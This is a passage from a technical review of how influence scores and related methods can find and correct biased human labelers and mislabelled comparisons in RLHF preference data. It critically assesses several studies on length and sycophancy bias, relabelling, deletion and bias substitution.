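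The results look better for groups drawn at random. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) removed random groups containing between 1% and 30% of the training data from three small image classifiers. The plain sum already ranked the groups well, and its errors were mainly in the size of the predicted effect. They measured this with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions. For a logistic regression with 30% of its data removed, rescaling the whole sum by a single factor gave a median $R^2$ of 0.891. Splitting each group into two clusters and rescaling them separately raised it to 0.945. However, they compared the predictions with the proximal Bregman response, not with full retraining. The comparisons from a labeler with a strong habit also resemble Heo and colleagues' similar groups more than these random ones.

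A labeler's total can also hide uneven work. A labeler with 200 comparisons that score +0.5 and 200 that score −0.5 has a total of zero, the same as a labeler whose 400 comparisons have no effect. The first labeler may be excellent at coding questions and careless with medical ones. Choi and colleagues found that the sum tended to be less accurate for groups whose members' scores varied more, so a wide spread in a labeler's scores is a useful warning. Averaging the scores separately by topic, or by which answer was longer, may show where the problem is.

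Averaging a labeler's influence scores may still miss habits that come and go. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether one rater's labels change with the conditions of annotation. If a labeler starts choosing the longer answer only at the end of a shift, an average over the whole week will dilute the change, but separate averages for each session could reveal it.

None of this evidence comes from labelers or reward models, so a developer who plans to act on a labeler's total influence score should check it by retraining without that labeler's comparisons. Retraining is impractical for checking every comparison, but checking three suspect labelers takes only three training runs.

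### Alice and Bob

Min and colleagues tested whether influence scores can correct a labeler's habit, using two simulated labelers. Alice is an expert with time to label only a small set, and Bob is a non-expert who labels a large one. Both judge answers from HelpSteer2, where people have rated each answer for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each labeler multiplies the four ratings by their own weights, adds the results and chooses the answer with the higher total.

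Alice's weights are the ones HelpSteer2's creators found best for RewardBench, and they penalise verbosity. Min and colleagues gave Bob five sets of weights in turn, chosen so that his labels would agree with Alice's 70–80% of the time. The last column, calculated from the printed weights, shows how closely each set's direction matches that of Alice's weights.

| Labeler | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Cosine similarity to Alice |
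|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.04 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 | 1 |
| Bob 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.36 |
| Bob 2 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 0.32 |
| Bob 3 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 0.40 |
| Bob 4 | 0.9 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 0.43 |
| Bob 5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.32 |

Bob rewards verbosity under all five sets of weights. Suppose one answer is two points more verbose than another but one point less correct. With his first set of weights, Bob rates the more verbose answer higher by 4.9 and chooses it. Alice rates it lower by 1.7 and chooses the other.

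The correction has five steps:

1. Bob labels 8,218 pairs, and Min and colleagues train a Llama-3-8B reward model on his labels.
2. They calculate the influence of each of Bob's comparisons on the loss over Alice's 432 pairs. (The paper gives 423 in one place.)
3. They split Bob's comparisons at the median score and treat the more harmful half as probably mislabelled.
4. For each comparison, they subtract the rejected answer's four ratings from the chosen answer's. A linear support vector machine, a method that looks for the best straight boundary between two classes, then finds the weights that separate the two halves.
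5. Bob replaces his old weights with these.

The method works because the rating differences, multiplied by Alice's weights, add up to a positive number when she agrees with Bob's choice and a negative number when she disagrees. If the influence scores perfectly separated these two groups of comparisons, Alice's weights would be the ideal boundary between them. The median split prevents perfect separation because it marks half of Bob's labels as suspect, while Alice disagrees with only 27% of them. Even a perfect ranking would put about 1,890 sound labels in the suspect half. The classifier can tolerate many such errors because it only has to find the overall direction that separates the halves.

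Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage points, from about 73% to 89%. The cosine similarity of their weights rose by 0.45, from an average of 0.36 to about 0.81. Min and colleagues repeated the correction with Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours instead of influence scores, and both methods made Bob worse on every measure. When Alice had labelled only 50 pairs, influence scores still worked reasonably well on average over 20 random selections.

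The reward model's accuracy rose by just 2.2 points, and the sampling error of a single accuracy figure on 432 pairs is also about two points. Averaging over five Bobs and testing on the same pairs each time reduces the noise, but the gain is still small compared with the improvement in Bob's labels. The experiment also used Alice's pairs both to calculate the influence scores and to measure the reward model's accuracy, which favours the method.

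The simulation omits a much simpler method, in which Alice labels 50 of Bob's pairs, which already have the four ratings, and Bob looks at where they disagree. At their initial rate of disagreement, he would find about 13 such pairs without training a reward model. A developer could also fit four weights to Alice's 432 labels. Min and colleagues rule this out by assuming that Bob can't see the ratings for Alice's pairs, but in practice someone could rate 50 pairs in an afternoon. Influence scores would be more useful where nobody can break the judgment down into a few ratings, but this experiment doesn't test that case.

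Real labelers would also be harder to correct. Alice and Bob share the same ratings and differ only in how they weigh them, while real people may disagree about whether an answer is correct. Bob makes no careless mistakes and adopts his new weights exactly. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a person would more likely learn from a few of the most and least helpful examples than from 8,218 scores, and recommend experiments with several labelers and real people. The simulation tests whether a known labeler can improve. Because it has only one Bob at a time, it doesn't test whether a developer can find the biased labeler in a team.

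### Which datasets say who chose?

Testing that on real people requires a dataset that links each choice to its labeler. MultiPref does this with a unique identifier for each annotator. It contains 10,461 comparisons labelled by 227 annotators, some of them domain experts. Even if only two people had labelled each comparison, annotators would have averaged 92 labels each, which is enough to detect someone who always picks the longer answer but far too few to detect a weak habit.

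HelpSteer2 doesn't include labeler identifiers, so Huang, Zong and colleagues grouped its labels by their position in the list of annotations, treating all labels in the same position as one person's. The six groups had reliabilities from 0.48 to 0.70, so position carries some information, but a developer can't use it to correct an individual labeler. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports that HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM also have several annotations per comparison. Several annotations are of little use for finding a biased labeler unless a developer can also tell which ones came from the same person.

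The method that Huang, Zong and colleagues used on MultiPref would be a natural alternative to influence scores. It uses the votes on each comparison to estimate which answer is better, then estimates how often each annotator picks that answer. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle, giving more weight each time to annotators with better records. The method needs no trusted set or gradients, but it does need several people to label the same comparisons. It also treats the consensus as the truth, so if most annotators favour long answers, the few who don't will look unreliable. Influence scores calculated with a trusted set that favours concise answers could identify the majority's habit.

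Min and colleagues' experiments don't use real annotator identities. Researchers could use MultiPref to compare methods directly by altering a few annotators' labels to favor longer responses, then checking whether influence scores, the consensus method or a simple count of how often each annotator chose the longer response identifies those annotators first.

### A biased labeler or a minority view?

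A labeler who consistently disagrees with the trusted set may value different qualities in an answer. Combining scores makes this problem worse, because a considered preference for detail that changes a third of someone's labels produces the same high average as a habit of judging answers by word count, and averaging over 400 comparisons makes the result look conclusive. A large average is strong evidence that the labeler differs from the trusted set, but it doesn't show that the labeler is wrong.

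Showing people the same material twice can separate a stable view from noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such repeats in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people give ratings instead of choosing between answers. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the same person's ratings of prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. A low average from someone this inconsistent is weak evidence of their values.

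However, consistency doesn't show whether a labeler's pattern is legitimate. Someone who always picks the longer answer will pass every repeat test. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about people who interpret the instructions differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply that meaning consistently. Better instructions would help in that case, whereas training a separate reward model for each group would treat a misunderstanding as a difference in values.

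Asking labelers for their reasons is tempting but unreliable, given that Wu's participants usually failed to notice when they were justifying a choice they hadn't made. A developer can learn more by changing the answers. For example, a labeler could compare an answer with a copy padded with repetition. Three kinds of labeler should then respond differently:

| Test | Careless labeler | Picks the longer answer | Values detail |
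|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair on another day | Choice often changes | Same choice | Same choice |
| Original answer against a padded copy | No clear pattern | Picks the padded copy | Picks the original |
| Scores recalculated with a trusted set from readers who value detail | Still looks harmful | May look helpful | Looks helpful |

The last test takes little compute if the developer has stored the compressed gradients, and it shows whether the verdict depends on whose preferences define harm. It can't separate the last two labelers on its own, because readers who value detail will often choose longer answers. Separating them would require a trusted set that includes padded answers those readers rejected.

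Excluding labelers before making these checks can change the conclusions drawn from the data. In PluriHarms, the more inconsistent labelers also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues couldn't predict who would be inconsistent from demographic, ideological or psychological traits, so the developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting different people. They also leave open whether filtering or reweighting the labelers would produce a better reward model.

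## What should be done with the comparisons that are flagged?

A developer with a ranked list of suspect comparisons can delete them, reverse their labels, keep them at a lower weight, or ask people to reread them. The right choice depends mainly on what share of the flagged labels are wrong, and this share usually falls further down the list.

### Four options when most flags are false alarms

In the length experiment by Min and colleagues, a list long enough to catch 80% of the planted flips would have about 25 wrong labels per 100 comparisons, including natural errors. The table shows what each option does to 100 comparisons from that list. It assumes that a person who rereads a comparison picks the wrong answer 9% of the time, as the rereadings of the original length data imply.

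| Action | Correct labels afterwards | Wrong labels afterwards | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Delete all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse all | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| Halve the weight of all | 75, counting as 37.5 | 25, counting as 12.5 | 0 |
| One person rereads and replaces the label | 91 | 9 | 100 |
| A second person rereads the disputed ones, and a label changes only if both dispute it | 95 | 5 | 130 |

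Reversing the flagged labels reduces errors only when more than half of them are wrong. If 25 of 100 are wrong, reversing them all triples the number of errors to 75, while deleting them all removes 75 good comparisons along with the 25 bad ones. Rereading the comparisons gives the best labels, but one reading may not be enough. If the reader's choice replaces the label, the share of wrong labels afterwards equals the reader's error rate. That rate is about 23% for the sycophancy data, so one rereading would leave nearly as large a share of errors as the length list had at the start.

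Voting theory suggests how low a lower weight should be. If several people vote on the same question and each is independently wrong with probability $q$, the best weight for a vote is

$$\log\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The weight $\ln((1-q)/q)$ is 1.10 for the flagged comparisons, where $q$, the share of wrong labels, is 25%. It is 1.73 for the unflagged comparisons, where $q$ is about 15%. Each flagged comparison should therefore count for a little under two thirds as much as an unflagged one. When $q$ is 50%, the weight is zero, which is equivalent to deleting the comparison. Above 50% the weight is negative, which is equivalent to reversing the label. Rereaders disputed 55% of the 100 most suspect natural length labels, excluding ties, so deletion is about right at the top of the ranking but too drastic further down.

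The formula is only a guide, because comparisons are votes on many related questions and the formula treats errors as random. If all the wrong labels favour long answers, for example, a lower weight reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

Yeh and Li's cleaning benchmark also favours deletion over reversal for labels that a committee of reward models disputed.

### Relabelling

Min and colleagues tested relabelling without human review. They reversed the labels with the most harmful scores and trained a new reward model on the result. They did this with batches equal to 50%, 100% and 150% of the number of planted flips, which for length means about 492, 984 and 1,476 comparisons. The table shows each model's accuracy on the held-out pairs. The "both" columns average the two accuracies, weighted by the number of pairs in each set.

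| Training labels | Concise (2,629 pairs) | Verbose (3,492 pairs) | Both | Less sycophantic (171 pairs) | More sycophantic (150 pairs) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the planted bias | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% | 55.6% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| 50% batch reversed | 54.5% | 42.8% | 47.9% | 62.0% | 73.3% | 67.3% |
| 100% batch reversed | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% | 62.0% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| 150% batch reversed | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% | 71.9% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
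| Crowdworkers' original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% | 62.6% | 74.0% | 67.9% |

For length, the largest batch raised accuracy on concise pairs by 14.2 points and lowered it on verbose pairs by 6.9. Min and colleagues call the loss relatively small, but there are more verbose pairs than concise ones, so accuracy on the whole held-out set rose only from 47% to 49%. The model trained on the original labels also scored 49%. Since the sampling error is about 0.6 points, 47% is clearly worse than chance and 49% is no better than chance.

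The two accuracies also show how often each model scores the shorter answer higher. After the largest batch of reversals, the model did so in 64% of the pairs where the crowdworker had preferred the shorter answer and 62% of the pairs where the crowdworker had preferred the longer one. Before relabelling, the figures were 50% and 55%. Relabelling mostly made the model more likely to score the shorter answer higher, and did little to help it distinguish when the shorter answer is better. Accuracy on concise pairs can't reveal this problem, because a model that always scored the shorter answer higher would get 100% on them.

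The largest batch did better on concise pairs than the original labels did. Overcorrection explains this better than Min and colleagues' suggestion that the batch also corrected biased labels already in Anthropic's data. Some of that correction probably happened, but if it were the main effect, accuracy on the whole set should have risen well above the 49% that the original labels gave, and it rose by only 0.3 points.

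A rough count supports this. If the scores of flipped and clean comparisons follow normal distributions that match the AUC of 0.80, the largest batch contains about 400 of the 984 planted flips. Reversing the labels in that batch would restore those 400 but overturn about 1,080 of the crowdworkers' choices, so the number of labels that differ from the originals would rise from 984 to about 1,660. Many of the overturned choices may have been mistakes, but comparisons that score as harmful to a concise trusted set also tend to be ones that the longer answer won.

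The sycophancy models did learn something about quality. The largest batch raised accuracy on all 321 pairs from 64% to 70%, or from 206 correct pairs to 225. The medium batch did worse than the small one, so differences of two or three points are probably chance. We can't tell whether the net gain of 19 pairs is more than chance without knowing how many pairs the two models ranked differently, which Min and colleagues don't report. They also leave out the 750 held-out comparisons that belong to neither set, so the table doesn't show whether relabelling helped or hurt on most of the data.

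Each experiment measured the improvement on the same set it used to compute the influence scores. For length, this probably matters little, because the scores depend only on the total gradient of 2,629 pairs, which contains almost no information about any single pair. For sycophancy, the total comes from only 171 pairs, so some of the 16-point gain could come from fitting the peculiarities of those pairs.

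### Removal

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias deleted comparisons instead, and measured accuracy on data not used in the scoring. Deleting the most harmful 10% of their summarisation comparisons raised accuracy by 1.5 points over training on the full data. They report that deleting 10% by influence also did better than deleting 10% at random. With 15% deleted, accuracy was about the same as with the full data.

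The gain is no larger than the sampling error of one accuracy figure on their 1,000 test pairs, and they say it isn't statistically significant. It also looks larger than it is, because it is the best result among several removal rates, judged on the test set itself. They would have needed about 3,500 test pairs to reliably detect a true gain of 1.5 points, assuming the two models disagree on one pair in ten.

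The simplified task leaves out the posts being summarised, which may also cause good labels to be flagged. Suppose a crowdworker rejected a fluent summary because it got a fact wrong. The label is correct, but a model can't detect the error without the post, so the comparison looks like noise. Deleting it might improve results on the simplified task but worsen them on the real task, where the post is included.

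Fein and Aranguiz-Dias repeated the experiment with gradient similarity, which ignores curvature. It found harmful comparisons about as well as random selection did, but it was better than influence at finding helpful ones. When they deleted the 30% of comparisons that gradient similarity ranked as most helpful, the retrained model's accuracy fell to chance. Deleting the 30% that influence ranked as most helpful left accuracy at roughly 56%. A six-point difference on 1,000 pairs is unlikely to be luck.

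The result for harmful comparisons is harder to believe because the two methods agreed strongly on which comparisons were the worst. If their lists of the worst 850 overlapped by 80%, for example, the two training sets would differ by only 170 comparisons out of about 8,500. Those 170 could explain the result, but chance is a simpler explanation for gains this small.

The methods hardly agreed on which comparisons were most helpful, and influence's weaker result there may come from a rough estimate of the curvature rather than from the use of curvature itself. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias estimated the curvature from 20 comparisons at a time, and noise in that estimate could push good comparisons down the list. A more exact calculation on the same data would show which explanation is right.

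### Keeping the middle of the ranking

Zhang and colleagues recommend deleting the comparisons at both ends of the ranking, the most helpful as well as the most harmful. In one experiment, training on the most helpful third led to overfitting, while training on the most harmful third raised the test loss and pushed the average margin below zero. Only training on the middle third lowered the loss steadily while the margin grew. Two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, showed the same pattern.

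Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's model collapsed when they deleted the most helpful comparisons, which seems to contradict this result, but they deleted from one end only. When the best 30% are removed and the worst are kept, the remaining comparisons push the model much less towards the trusted labels, and may push it away from them. Cutting both ends leaves the average direction roughly where it was, as a trimmed mean stays near the centre of the data. The two studies also use different measures of success, a reward model's accuracy in one and the quality of a chatbot's answers in the other.

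For their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the two fast proxies for influence. They kept only the comparisons with middling values on both and trained on that selection with DPO. A language-model judge compared the answers with those from before DPO, with a correction for length. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions:

| Model | Share kept | All comparisons | Random selection | Selected by GPT-4 ratings | Selected by a reward model | Selected by the proxies |
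|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 78.4% | 75.9% | 81.1% | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 63.9% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 69.4% | 71.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 64% | 67.1% | 64.0% | 67.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 52% | 66.2% | 68.2% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 76.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 56% | 73.5% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 85.2% |

The random selections did about as well as the full data, so training on fewer comparisons doesn't help in itself. The proxies beat a random selection of the same size by 7 to 12 points on every model, which is much stronger evidence than relabelling or pruning has produced. An outside reward model, which needs no trusted set, achieved a good part of the same gain. Zhang and colleagues also report average improvements over full-data training, such as a relative improvement of 11.4% (8.8 percentage points) for Llama across four benchmarks.

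Zhang and colleagues tuned the cut-offs for "middling", and results got worse when they cut too much. On Qwen, a rival method that selects by margin did slightly better than theirs on UltraFeedback's test prompts (67.8% against 67.3%), as did one that generates new answers for the model to learn from on AlpacaEval (74.1% against 71.5%).

On Pythia-410M, the smallest model, they could afford to calculate the gradient scores themselves and select the middle of that ranking. The two selections led to nearly identical results:

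| Training data for Pythia-410M | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval | Vicuna-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 75.3% | 73.5% | 69.4% |
| Selected by the proxies | 86.1% | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| Selected by gradient scores | 85.4% | 86.2% | 84.4% |

The proxies are therefore good enough for selection at this size, but the result is less useful as evidence for influence functions, because the gradient scores leave out the Hessian and had no clear advantage over two forward passes.

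Zhang and colleagues then trained two 8-billion-parameter models on the discarded comparisons. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval was 61.2%, compared with 78.4% when it was trained on all the data, and Qwen's was 58.3%, compared with 63.9%. The discarded set is only about half the size of the selected one, and it mixes comparisons from both extremes. The experiment therefore shows that the discarded data are worse as a whole, but not which extreme makes them worse.

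They conclude more broadly that a comparison's quality depends on the model, so good data for one model may be bad for another. As evidence, they show that selections for different models overlap only partly, and overlap more within the Pythia family than between families. Selecting Qwen's data by GPT-4's ratings also lowered its win rate on Vicuna-Bench from 62% to 52%, though that test has only 80 prompts. A model plausibly gains little from a comparison it already ranks correctly, but partial overlap shows only that the scores differ between models, not that one model's selection would harm another. Training Llama on Qwen's selection, and Qwen on Llama's, would test this directly.

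However, Wang and colleagues' weights carried over from one reward model to others. A comparison that teaches a bad habit may do so in most models, while how useful it is for teaching something new depends on what the model has already learned.

### Rewriting instead of reweighting

Deletion, reversal and lower weights all use the answers already in the dataset. Luo and colleagues found that deleting fine-tuning examples or giving them extra weight had erratic effects on how often language models decline unanswerable questions, such as how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world. They also tried writing new responses for the same examples.

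Luo and colleagues kept the instructions but replaced the responses, either with statements that the question has no reliable answer or with direct answers. The statements consistently made the models decline to answer more often, the direct answers made them decline less often, and the effects lasted through much more of the training.

New responses would change the model's behaviour whichever examples received them, so the important control was to rewrite random examples in the same way, which had a much smaller effect. The influence scores had therefore identified examples where rewriting matters, even though they predicted the effect of deletion poorly. Examples at both ends of the ranking were useful to rewrite. Rewriting those scored as helpful often caused a large early shift that later faded, while the effect of rewriting those scored as harmful tended to grow more slowly, although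 the pattern varied between models.

Reversing a label can only change which of two existing answers is preferred. If a long, wrong answer beat a short, vague one, the model would learn little from either label. A developer could instead ask someone to write a short, correct answer and pair it with the long one. The new comparison would favour both brevity and accuracy, and nobody would have to decide which of two bad answers is better. Luo and colleagues didn't study comparisons, so the idea is untested for reward models, and it takes more work per comparison than rereading.

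### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

The reversals that favour short answers also favour any other traits that short answers share. Lamparth and colleagues measured one such link in 14,375 responses by eight language models to people who described a personal conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged all of these people to be at fault. Responses that sided with the person were on average 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the prompt.

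To see how this could affect relabelling, suppose a linear reward model scores answers on quality, length and flattery, and its weight on flattery is zero. In each of 500 comparisons, the chosen answer is one unit longer than the rejected one and 0.3 units less flattering. With 15,000 training comparisons and an inverse Hessian of 5 times the identity matrix, reversing all 500 labels lowers the weight on length by 0.17 and raises the weight on flattery by 0.05. The new weight on flattery is small, but when two answers are equal in quality and length, the model now always scores the more flattering one higher. Min and colleagues wouldn't have noticed such a change, because they tested the length models only on length and the sycophancy models only on sycophancy.

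Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, and they produced a case of it by training a chatbot. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a recent reward model, and subtracted a penalty for each token. They tried three sizes of penalty, including none, with four training runs for each:

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
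| Confidence that the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the length penalty had worked. The same training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the damage. The model probably dropped caveats to save space, which made its answers sound more certain. The experiment penalised length in the reward rather than relabelling the data, so it shows a risk of relabelling but doesn't measure the effect.

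Standard checks on a reward model can miss a failed correction. Lamparth and colleagues judge a correction by its effect on the chatbot after training. It succeeds if the true quality of the answers rises and no other unwanted feature changes. It substitutes one bias for another if another unwanted feature changes and quality fails to rise, and it overcorrects if quality falls without any such change. They prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish these outcomes, even if the true quality of every answer is known. In their proof, they change only the language model at the start of training and get different outcomes with the same reward model, correction and test answers. This shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

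They also tested two published methods for correcting length bias, using five reward models to pick the best of several answers. One method reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled the answers to all prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, though, four of the five models now preferred shorter answers, and in three of those the new preference was stronger than the old one. The correlation within each prompt is the one that matters, because a chatbot trained against such a model chooses between answers to one prompt.

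Deleting comparisons that contradict the rest of the data also widens the reward model's margins, which accuracy doesn't measure. If one label in five goes against some feature, the best-fitting margin for that feature is $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. If a developer deletes enough of these comparisons to reduce the share to one in ten, the margin rises to 2.20. The ranking stays the same, but the scores are 58% further apart. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model is unchanged, the chatbot will then follow the reward model more aggressively, including its remaining biases.

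### How to test a correction

A convincing test would train otherwise identical reward models on the full dataset, the corrected dataset, and a dataset with the same number of comparisons deleted or reversed at random. For a length correction, a stricter control would reverse random comparisons that the longer answer had won, with the same spread of length differences as the flagged ones. Any such reversal favours short answers, so if this control improves accuracy on concise pairs as much as correcting the flagged comparisons does, the influence scores have added nothing. Min and colleagues' retraining experiment has neither control.

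Each version also needs several training runs with different random seeds. If the standard deviation of accuracy between runs is one point, five runs per version are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 1.8 points, while a difference of one point requires about 16 runs per version. The developer should also recalculate the influence scores for some of these runs to see how stable the ranking is.

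The evaluation data must not be used to compute the scores or to choose how many comparisons to change. For a length correction, the results should report accuracy on concise pairs, on verbose pairs, and on both together in their natural proportions. It helps to have people relabel these pairs without seeing the original labels. Otherwise, where the evaluation labels share a bias that the reward model has correctly unlearned, the model's correct answers are counted as errors.

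The last step is to use the corrected reward model. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using it either to pick the best of several answers or to run a short course of reinforcement learning, with at least two different starting models. They would then measure the true quality of the answers and whichever of length, confidence and sycophancy the correction was meant to change. They also recommend reporting the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the correction. Picking the best of several answers requires no further training, so a developer who can't afford reinforcement learning can still compare the answers that the old and new reward models choose.
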